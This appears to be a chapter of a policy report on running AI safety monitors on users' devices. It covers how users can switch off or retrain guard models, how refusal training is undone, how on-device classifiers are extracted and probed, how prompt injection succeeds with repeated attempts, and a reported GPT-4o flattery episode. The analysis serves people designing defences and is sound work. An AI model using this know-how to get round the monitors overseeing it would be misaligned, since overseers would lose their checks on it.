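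A local monitor can check messages without sending anything off the device, but the system it is part of often still sends data. If a guard on a laptop checks a question and passes it to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the question, runs its own checks and stores the conversation as usual. The guard protects only the messages that it blocks or that the user withdraws after a warning. That can still matter a great deal to a company if it stops an employee from pasting in client records.

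Many products divide the work this way. Apple pairs a small on-device model with a larger one that runs on its servers. It built those servers so that a phone can verify their software before sending anything, which reduces the exposure, but the content still leaves the phone. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even its own staff cannot read them, while automated systems look for safety problems. It also plans to let a small team review the most serious cases, so the design will need a way to reveal a conversation to them.

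An app can also pass on a verdict. Google Messages has to receive SafetyCore's verdict to blur a picture, and another app could send such a verdict to its own servers. A verdict is much easier to store, count and search than a picture, although the app already has the picture and could classify it without SafetyCore. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, where only the sender and the recipient can read the messages, a verdict sent to the app's maker would reveal something the encryption was meant to hide. Proposals for phones to scan messages for the state raise the same problem.

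Monitoring on the phone is more private than monitoring on a server, but a server could not have read encrypted chats at all, so for those chats the phone's check adds monitoring instead of replacing a server's. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) describes using encrypted messaging so that only the two people in a conversation see its content, and objects that Google is "looking at my incoming and outgoing pictures". That overstates what happens if Google keeps its promise. A Google spokesperson told The Hacker News, in *Android SafetyCore* (2025), that users control the service.

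Keeping the checks on the device answers only part of the privacy objection. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* describes how SafetyCore appeared on people's phones without an interface or settings of its own. Google Play counted more than a billion installations. Many of those people had not asked for software that could classify their pictures, and they had to rely on Google's account of what it did.

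Keeping everything on the device increases privacy but reduces safety. If the man in Florida had used a model and a monitor that ran only on his laptop, the monitor might have blocked his requests, but OpenAI would have had nothing to report. A local monitor also can't compare requests from many accounts, which is why Anthropic requires temporary storage for its strongest models. Someone who only wants their phone to blur unwanted pictures gives up very little, because the phone can do that without anyone else knowing.

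## Why a user who controls the machine can switch the monitor off

When a monitor restrains its user, moving it from a server to a phone or laptop immediately puts two of the server's guarantees in doubt: coverage (everything the monitor should check passes through it) and integrity (the monitor runs as its maker built it). The argument against them is short:

1. The monitor is separate from the model or app it checks.
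2. Whoever controls a machine decides what runs on it.
3. The user controls the machine.
4. Therefore, the monitor runs only while the user allows it.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but they are not equally true of every device.

### A filter beside the model

Because the guard is separate from the main model, it is easy to update, but the main model can also write a reply without it.

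*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters "very valuable" to release with models that anyone can download, but "trivial" for users to disable. It leaves filters off its list of 16 unsolved technical problems because it covers only safeguards that users can't trivially disable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same judgement about content filters. Neither work reports an experiment on this point, but one is hardly needed, since the person who runs an open-weight model also chooses which other programs run with it.

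The model's maker probably won't find out that the filter is gone because, as Casper and colleagues note, there is generally no way to monitor open-weight models centrally. Developers can also build the safeguard into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, but users can alter an open-weight model too.

### What an administrator can do

Microsoft says much the same about control of a machine in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix. Among the boundaries that the criteria say Windows should enforce between more and less trusted software is one that keeps ordinary programs away from the kernel, the core of the operating system. This boundary doesn't apply to administrators, who have full rights over a machine. Microsoft explains that administrators "are in control of the security of a device" and can disable its security features or uninstall its security updates.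 By default, Microsoft doesn't issue a security update for a flaw that only lets an administrator tamper with the kernel.

The owner of a home computer is usually its administrator, so they can turn off a monitor just as they can turn off other security software. Windows does keep a few things from administrators, and in May 2026 Microsoft added to its list a feature that stops them from copying out certain encryption keys. A feature like that can keep a secret from the owner, but it doesn't stop the owner from turning off a monitor.

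### Locked phones and managed laptops

The assumption that the user controls the machine is much weaker for an iPhone. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that these systems run only code signed with an Apple-issued certificate. A signature is a number that the signer computes from a program using a secret key. If someone changes the program, the signature no longer matches, and only the holder of the key can make a new one. The phone would therefore not run monitor software that the user had altered.

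App stores add a second check. Outside the European Union, people can get iPhone and iPad apps only from Apple's App Store, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. Developers must identify themselves, and each app must pass automated and human review. Someone who wanted to distribute an app for interfering with a monitor would have to give Apple their name and get the app past its reviewers.

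Macs and Android devices are less restrictive. Under its default settings, a Mac runs apps from outside the store only if they carry a developer's signature and have passed a check by Apple, as Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains. Android users can still install apps from developers whose identity Google hasn't verified, but only after a restart and a one-day wait that Google designed to disrupt scams. They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google's new verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, Forsythe reports, and Google plans to extend them worldwide in 2027.

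On a managed laptop, the employer restricts the user by keeping the administrator rights. An employee with an ordinary account can run programs and save files but can't remove protected software. Microsoft sells companies security software with a "tamper protection" feature, which helps stop people changing security settings on their own machines. It works less well if the employee also has administrator rights, perhaps because their job involves installing software. Microsoft warns that on Macs, a local administrator can still tamper with the software in some ways unless the organisation manages the whole configuration centrally.

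With these locks in place, the power to switch the monitor off passes from the user to Apple on an iPhone, or to the employer on a company laptop. The locks make tampering harder, but a user may still manage it. Huang and colleagues describe a model shipped to a phone as having left the boundary that its developer controls, and they conclude that existing defences for such models give only partial protection and reduce speed and convenience.

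A signature also doesn't stop a user from turning the monitor off in settings the maker provided. For example, a Pixel user can turn off Scam Detection without changing Google's software. To keep a monitor running against the user's wishes, someone has to lock the setting as well as the software, as Google does for supervised children.

Locking every device would strengthen the monitor but heavily burden everyone else. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) examines this problem for age checks, some of which also run on the user's device. It warns that lawmakers who want effective checks may be tempted to forbid people from installing open-source software, which anyone can inspect and change. It cites a proposed California law that would apply to all operating systems, including open-source ones such as Linux. A rule like that would restrict programmers and hobbyists who have no interest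 in evading an age check.

### Losing coverage without tampering

Harmful content can get past a monitor that nobody has tampered with, even on a fully locked phone where every program is signed. Android's SafetyCore checks a picture only when an app requests it, so pictures that arrive in an app that never makes the request go unchecked. On an iPhone, if an app contains a language model other than Apple's, the app's developer has to supply the checks and may not do so.

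A person can also use another device. If a monitor on a company laptop blocks an employee from pasting client records into a chatbot, the employee can type them into a chatbot on a personal phone. Someone who wants an unmonitored model can run one at home. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small open models to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI later estimated that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though the largest open-weight models need more than one graphics card.

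Monitors on servers have this gap too, because a company's monitor checks only requests to that company's model, but the company doesn't claim that it checks anything else. A parent who hears that a child's phone blurs nude pictures may reasonably think it does so in every app.

A monitor that watched the whole screen would cover all the apps on a phone, and MobileGrail's guard already works from the screen while an AI agent operates the phone. But such a monitor would also see everything private on the screen, and it couldn't see what the user does on a second phone.

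### What a removable monitor still prevents

A monitor can be useful even if its users can remove it, because many of them won't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, says that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious users remain a concern. It adds that hosting sites can significantly hinder casual misusers by taking down a dangerous model, though determined people can find copies elsewhere.

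As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people intend to misuse a model that comes with a local monitor. If 100 of them remove the monitor and it catches 90% of the attempts by the other 900, it stops 810 people. The 190 who succeed are the 100 who removed it and the 90 it missed.

In general, if N people intend misuse, a share r of them remove the monitor and it catches a share c of the rest, then

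number stopped = N × (1 − r) × c

The table varies the two shares.

| Share who remove the monitor | Share of the rest it catches | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 810 | 190 |
| 10% | 95% | 855 | 145 |
| 5% | 90% | 855 | 145 |
| 10% | 100% | 900 | 100 |
| 50% | 90% | 450 | 550 |

Starting from the figures in the first row, a developer gains as much by halving the number of people who remove the monitor as by halving its misses. Even a perfect monitor cannot stop the 100 people who removed it. If half of the people remove it, most of the misuse succeeds, however well the monitor catches misuse in the requests it checks.

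Stopping 810 people out of 1,000 is a large benefit if the harm is frequent and fairly small each time, such as abusive messages. Each person stopped means fewer victims, and the remaining cases don't cancel that gain.

The result is much worse if a single successful misuse could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each person who gets the model's help has a 1% chance, independent of the others, of causing one. Without the monitor, 1,000 people get help and a catastrophe is almost certain. With it, 190 people get help, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85%. The monitor prevents 81% of the misuse but lowers the risk of catastrophe by only about 15 percentage points. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, the monitor cuts the risk from about 63% to about 17%, which is still too high to accept routinely when releasing a model.

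The example also treats all 1,000 people as equally dangerous, which probably overstates how much harm the monitor prevents. People who take the trouble to remove it are likely to be more determined than those who don't. If each of the 100 would do ten times as much harm as each of the others, stopping 810 of the others prevents only about 43% of the total harm.

### How many people change a default

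These calculations depend heavily on the share of users who remove the monitor, and nobody seems to have measured that share among people who intend misuse. The closest evidence comes from research on defaults, the settings that apply unless someone changes them.

Defaults generally have a strong effect on what people choose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, that would raise the share choosing an option from half to roughly three-quarters. But the effect varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

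Instagram blurs pictures in private messages if they seem to contain nudity. When Meta announced the feature, Reuters' *Meta to blur Instagram messages containing nudity* (2024) reported that the check would run on the user's device and be on by default for users under 18, while Meta would encourage adults to turn it on. According to Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025), 99% of people have kept the feature on since its worldwide release.

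That 99% figure comes from the company itself and doesn't mean that 99% of people would accept any monitor. Meta tells parents that teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to turn the protection off. Users also have little reason to turn it off, because they can open a blurred picture anyway. In June 2025, over 40% of the blurred pictures people received stayed blurred. The feature also influenced forwarding. In May, people who saw a warning before forwarding a suspected nude picture decided against it about 45% of the time.

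People are much less likely to adopt a filter if they have to ask for it. TechRadar's *New UK broadband customers rejecting Cameron's porn blocker* reports figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on three internet providers that offered new customers a network-level family filter. Only 8% of Sky's new customers opted in, 5% of BT's and 4% of Virgin Media's. The contrast with Instagram is suggestive but not a clean test, because the filter applied to entire households, many of which may have had no children.

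A field experiment on search engines gives better evidence of why people keep a default, and for how long. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the searches of 2,354 desktop internet users in the United States. They offered one randomly chosen group $10 to change their default search engine for two days, and guided them through the change. After that, the group got no further instructions or payments.

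Among the Google users in this group, 81% accepted the offer and switched to Microsoft's Bing. Bing's share of their searches was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 38% of those who had kept using Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back. Allcott and colleagues estimate from a model of the data that about a third of users are persistently inattentive, and that the effort of switching has almost no effect on which search engine people use.

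This suggests that a monitor's default can last even if the off switch is easy to find, because many people never think about it, but that the effect fades, since Bing had lost more than half of the searches within two months. Allcott and colleagues caution that their participants were better educated and richer than the average American adult, and that switching may be harder on phones.

Users would probably be less likely to leave a monitor on through inattention than they were to keep Bing. A search engine that someone doesn't much like still returns results, but a monitor reminds people it is there by blocking them when they want something. Someone planning misuse would notice it on the first attempt, and so would many honest users if it flagged harmless texts as often as the phone version of Shieldstral did in testing.

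## Safeguards built into the model itself, and what research on open weights has found

Because users can remove a separate monitor without changing the model it checks, developers have also tried to build safeguards into the model's weights. They can train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, train it to make it hard to modify later, or leave dangerous material out of its training data.

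Suppose someone asks an open-weight model for help making a dangerous virus. A model trained to refuse has learned the relevant biology but declines to answer. Tamper-resistant training is meant to suppress that knowledge so thoroughly that restoring it takes a lot of work. With data filtering, the model never learned the biology, so any answer it gave would be of little use.

### Trained refusals

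Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to train a model to refuse harmful requests in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, an expert review. People rate the model's answers, and training then makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters score a polite refusal above instructions for a crime, the model learns to refuse. The method is well established, but the ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete.

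Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place, so anyone with the weights can undo the refusals by training the model further. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

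Most people who use a modified model didn't modify it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Even if an expert needs a week to remove a model's refusals, those refusals don't protect against someone who can find the expert's copy.

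People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data eroded them. If a clinic trained a model further on its own notes so that it wrote better letters to patients, the clinic would have to test the model again to find out whether it still refused what it should.

Some open-weight models refuse too few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. In 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. Its limited skill hindered it more than its safeguards did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5.

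### Training that resists later changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing a safeguard about as expensive as training the model again. Many of these methods are forms of "unlearning", which means suppressing knowledge a trained model already has. One of them, circuit breaking, is meant to leave the model's internal signals unchanged on harmless text while pushing them in an unrelated direction on harmful text, so that the model can no longer process the harmful subject properly.

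Researchers measure resistance partly in training steps, each of which is a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested these defences, even the best failed within several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

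Safeguards can fail partly because developers prepare a model for only a few kinds of modification, while a user can choose any kind. Unlearning may also hide knowledge instead of deleting it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them take more effort.

Making a model harder and more expensive to modify still protects against people with little money, patience or skill. But if someone who succeeds publishes the modified model, others can use it without repeating the work. Tamper resistance therefore protects most when few people want the modified version, or when those who make it have reasons not to share it.

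### Leaving dangerous material out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of data filtering. The team, most of whom worked at the research group EleutherAI or the British government's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models were identical in design, but some were trained on all the text and others on a filtered version.

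Researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons without handling dangerous information, so they worked instead with harmless facts that experts had chosen for their connection to dangerous ones.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for key terms and passed those with fewer than two, about 92% of the main collection. A small classifier could then judge whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller one used at the end of training. This also removed many harmless biology documents.

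This classifier does much the same job as a guard model, but it checks the developer's training documents instead of the user's messages. It runs on the developer's computers before the user receives anything, so the user can't switch it off.

Measuring what a model didn't know was difficult, because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects unrelated to biology did not appear to drop.

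O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless further training did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A clinic could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring that knowledge.

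O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little cost. They suggest the real obstacle would be getting good text on the missing subject. The harmless research datasets they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to obtain. Casper and colleagues are less sure this would be a meaningful obstacle, and no one has measured how much such text an attacker would need.

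### What filtering cannot remove

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every combination of attacks. The models' ability to use supplied information matters more as people connect them to search engines, though someone who can already find the right passage may gain less from the model.

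Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, while a model can still write an insult by combining ordinary words it learned from the remaining text.

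Most of what a local monitor checks for is harmful everyday language, such as threats, harassment, encouragement of self-harm and scam messages, rather than technical knowledge. Even if developers filtered technical knowledge out of the training data perfectly, refusals and monitors would still have to catch these.

Filtering also hurts honest users, because it removes knowledge for everyone. A guard model might let a virologist's question through and block a similar one from someone who has described an attack, but a model without the knowledge can help neither of them. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers can get around this by connecting the model to a restricted library for users it trusts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who connects what to it.

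### The contrary result for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, with much less effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The gpt-oss model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, although they had expected it to do worse.

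This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. Half of a large collection of biology papers probably still contains most of the important facts, because many papers include the same ones. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every document on their subject. They also compared models that differed only in their safeguards, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works seems to depend on how developers do it, and that developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

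Wallace and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, which is that if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker who put that data back might not gain much.

Besides filtering, OpenAI tested deliberately modified versions of its own models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a proper risk assessment should cover the ways in which a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI did not release the modified versions, and its safety advisers concluded that even these did not reach the level of biological or hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "High". Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The test adds no protection, but the developer learns from it how much harm would follow if every safeguard failed.

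### Tests of filtering in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their filter hid only the medical words and phrases in a document. By contrast, if a news report about a war includes one paragraph on an outbreak of disease, a filter that works on whole documents has to discard the report or keep the paragraph.

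Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. When individual words were hidden during training, the largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

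The finer filter also lasted longer. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training as it did after a leading unlearning method. After whole-document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found for such filtering with larger models and different comparisons. How much longer filtering lasts seems to depend heavily on what the developer removes and which alternative it is compared with.

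Rathi and Radford tested whether a model could still learn to refuse questions on a subject it had barely seen in training. A model trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Hiding words can therefore work together with refusal training. When whole documents were removed instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

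These experiments used small models, but Moonshot has filtered the training data for a very large one. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it places in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. Moonshot says it reduced the model's hacking ability.

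Hacking may be an especially hard subject to filter because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines says it is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence at all. For now, the evidence for filtering is strongest for whole fields of specialised knowledge, such as medicine or a branch of biology, that a model can lack and still be useful for other work.

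### When safeguards on a server fail

Safeguards on a company's server fail too. Bengio and colleagues collected figures that developers reported on prompt injection for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. In prompt injection, an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. Skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The success rate has fallen slightly over time.

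The number of attempts matters a great deal. As a simplification, suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, each attempt has about a 6.7% chance of success. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 19% with three attempts and about 97% with fifty. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances probably rise faster than this.

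A server operator can use those failures to detect an attack. If an attacker needs ten tries to succeed, the operator may notice the nine rejected requests in its records before the tenth attempt and slow down or ban the account. On a private computer, an attacker can make thousands of attempts without anyone else knowing.

The operator can also fix the weakness for every user. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss, because no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

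Detection, bans and fixes all have limits. An attack that looks like an ordinary request may raise no alarm. Tse and colleagues note that some companies let customers train hosted models further, and that this can override safeguards on a server too. A banned user can open another account, and still has any answers already received. These measures are therefore most useful against harms that require repeated help, such as a long fraud campaign, and least useful when one answer is enough.

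### A guard model is also a set of weights

The research on open weights tested models that write text, but much of it should also apply to guard models. For example, someone who has the weights of Llama Guard can retrain it to change its verdicts, just as they could train a chatbot to stop refusing.

A guard may be an easier target than a chatbot. A person who removes a chatbot's refusals wants to keep its other abilities, so they have to avoid damaging them. They don't have that constraint with a guard, because they only need it to stop blocking. Tamper-resistant training would add little on a machine where the user can delete the guard. It could help on a managed laptop or a supervised phone if the device's restrictions protected the program but left the model file exposed.

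Data filtering is the most durable of the three safeguards, but it suits guards badly because a guard usually has to learn to recognise harmful content from examples of it, as the phone guard built by Nakka and colleagues did. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A guard trained without examples of dangerous biology might likewise recognise that a question was about viruses but be unable to distinguish a student's question from an attacker's, so it would have to block both or neither.

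Accidental damage is a more ordinary risk. An app developer might train a guard further to recognise users' slang and, without noticing, make it worse at identifying threats. After adapting a guard, a developer should therefore rerun the original tests, including those for categories the new training did not cover.

Tse and colleagues still see value in releasing guard models alongside open weights, because the guards help prevent accidental misuse and give other developers a starting point. A main model trained on filtered data can back up such a guard. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 people intending misuse removed the monitor. Any of them who wanted specialised knowledge that the developer had filtered out would be left with a model that had never learned it, but filtering would not stop anyone who wanted help writing abusive messages.

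## Copying the monitor, and replacing it once its weaknesses are known

A signature stops a phone from running altered monitor software, but it doesn't hide the model inside. When the monitor runs on a server, outsiders never receive its weights, but a phone has to store them to calculate a verdict. Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of a model that its maker did not mean to hand over.

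If a monitor is no longer secret and people can study it until they find messages it misjudges, its maker has to replace it more quickly. Replacing it is harder on millions of phones than on one company's servers.

### What a copy makes possible

If a monitor runs on a server, its operator can notice repeated attempts to get past it, as with a chatbot's safeguards. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the frequency, origin and similarity of queries can all reveal an attacker. Someone with a copy of the monitor can test it unseen and without limit, and can also read its score. If they find a picture that the copy misjudges, other phones with the same version will probably misjudge it too, because they have the same weights.

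The owner of a home computer hardly needs a copy of the monitor to evade it, since they can delete it. A copy is more useful to someone who can't remove the monitor, such as an employee with a managed laptop or a scammer trying to get past the detector on a stranger's phone. Copying is therefore a threat even to monitors that their users want to keep.

Keeping a model on a server doesn't make it completely secret either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how outsiders can clone a model by repeatedly querying it and observing its answers. Nayan and colleagues repeated one published cloning experiment and reached an accuracy of 92% to 94%. They couldn't extend it to models from real apps, because none of the eight in a suitable format would load. An operator can make cloning harder by giving misleading answers to unusual queries, which cut the clone's accuracy to 14.3%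 in one published test. That defence would rarely suit a safety monitor, though, because unusual messages may be the ones it most needs to judge correctly.

### How well apps protect their models

Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found about 16,500 models in them. Many apps contained identical files, so only about 3,000 of the models were distinct. The researchers could take 48.81% of all the models, or 33.83% of the distinct ones, straight from the apps because the developers had left them unprotected.

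The first percentage is higher because apps reuse unprotected models more often. About 1,000 different unprotected models appeared roughly 8,000 times, or eight times each, while the other 2,000 appeared about four times each. An earlier survey that Nayan and colleagues cite found a single model in more than 80 apps. If someone finds an error in a model like that, all of those apps probably share it.

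These figures cover models for many kinds of task, and most of the apps predate the use of guard models on phones. They are good evidence of how carelessly app developers have treated models in general, but they don't give a failure rate for safety monitors.

Encrypted models were much harder to copy. Nayan and colleagues tried to recover ten of them from running apps and did not get a complete, usable copy of any. Some apps never started the model, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. Most of these obstacles had little to do with encryption, and they might not arise for a monitor that already runs on the attacker's own phone. Decryption was fast, taking a Pixel 6 phone 0.02 seconds for a 1-megabyte file.

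Huang and colleagues also consider model stealing "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and unusual software. They add that someone who has a model may not be able to exploit it. A person who finds a picture that a classifier misjudges still has to get that picture onto someone else's phone.

### Defences against copying

Huang and colleagues sort the defences into four types and report what individual systems cost to run. The table gives one example of each.

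| Defence | What it does | Cost in one system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Disguises the model's structure and weights | About 20% more memory and 1% more delay | The model still has to work, so an attacker may learn about it while it runs |
| Authorisation | Makes the model useless without a key tied to the app | Start-up takes 50–69% longer | The check runs in software that the attacker may control |
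| Isolated hardware | Runs the model in a protected part of the processor | A language model's first token takes 5–28% longer | Mobile AI software lacks widely adopted support for it |
| Watermarking | Lets the maker prove that a model is a copy | Accuracy falls by up to 12.76% | Converting the copy to another format may spoil the evidence |

Obfuscation slows attackers but doesn't stop them. In a second system that Huang and colleagues describe, it reduced weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52%. Watermarking can help a company take action against a competitor that ships the company's model. It does little for people who rely on a safety monitor, because an attacker can test a copy in private, where nobody else will check it for a watermark.

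Much of the research on defences has the same commercial purpose, and the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence papers on adversarial attacks. Preventing copying helps against these attacks indirectly, because an attacker without a copy has less information. It gives no protection once a copy has leaked.

The shortage may be less serious than it looks, since the review covers only research on models that run on devices. It mentions an earlier survey that found adversarial training (training a model on inputs crafted to fool it) to be practical even on tiny microcontrollers. Still, monitors on ordinary phones are vulnerable. In September 2025, researchers reported copying the image classifier in Android's SafetyCore and then evading its detection.

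### Whether a monitor should depend on secrecy

If copying is hard to prevent, a maker might do better to assume that attackers already have the monitor and publish it for everyone else. Security specialists widely distrust "security by obscurity" in ordinary software, which is protection that works only while outsiders don't know how a system is built. They prefer to let outsiders look for faults that the maker can then fix.

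Many guard models are already public. Meta published Llama Guard, and in October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that apply whatever written policy a developer gives them. ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source safety tools, argues that such tools must be open so that people can audit and modify them. The games company Roblox has shared several of its classifiers through ROOST, including one that checks voice chat in 30 languages. Roblox also released test data to help other organisations build and test classifiers that detect people sharing personal information.

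Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's new safety tools* that experts disagreed about OpenAI's release. David Krueger, a professor at the Canadian AI institute Mila, said the release would help attackers as well as defenders by making it easier to develop ways to bypass these classifiers and similar safeguards. Prompts that work against open models sometimes also work against closed ones, so publishing one guard could weaken others.

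Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that openness might cause "short-term pain", but expected it to produce stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford argued that determined people will get through anyway, while open guards help developers to stop the less determined. Trager and colleagues had recently discovered by accident a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

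Mavroudis's argument depends on makers being able to fix the faults that outsiders find, and faults are harder to fix in a learned classifier than in most software. In a well-designed cipher, only the key has to be secret, and the owner can replace a leaked key without changing the cipher. A classifier has no separate key. The same weights produce its errors and its correct verdicts, so training it to correct one error may leave similar ones in place or create new ones. Guards such as Shieldstral and Llama Guard missed some harmful texts even in tests where nobody was trying to fool them.

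Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters also have limits in principle. They consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the language model it protects. Under an assumption from cryptography, they show that for some models there are harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones, because recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do in time. They prove a similar limit for filters that check the model's answers, when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot by themselves make it safe.

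Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many errors a real guard makes or how easily someone could find them. It also isn't a reason to keep the filter's weights secret, since the filter fails on these prompts whether or not anyone has seen the weights.

Keeping a local monitor's weights unpublished probably delays attackers, which is useful if the maker spends that time finding and fixing errors. But a determined attacker may eventually get a copy, while most honest researchers will not try to extract one. Attackers could then know the monitor's weaknesses before the maker has had much outside help in finding them. Publishing the weights avoids that problem but makes attackers' work easier from the first day, so it is easiest to justify when the maker can get fixes to users quickly.

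### How corrections reach phones

Google updates Android's system services automatically by default and delivers some of them, including SafetyCore, as separate packages. It can therefore replace SafetyCore without releasing a new version of Android, and such an update could also change what SafetyCore detects. Google publishes transparency logs meant for verifying its claims about the package.

Gemini Nano, Google's on-device language model, also has its own route for updates. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, a system module called AICore manages the model's updates and safety features. 9to5Google (2026) reports that when a new version arrives, the phone may keep the old one for up to three days so that it can switch back immediately if the update causes an error. This helps if the new model fails to run, but probably not if it runs smoothly and misjudges people's messages.

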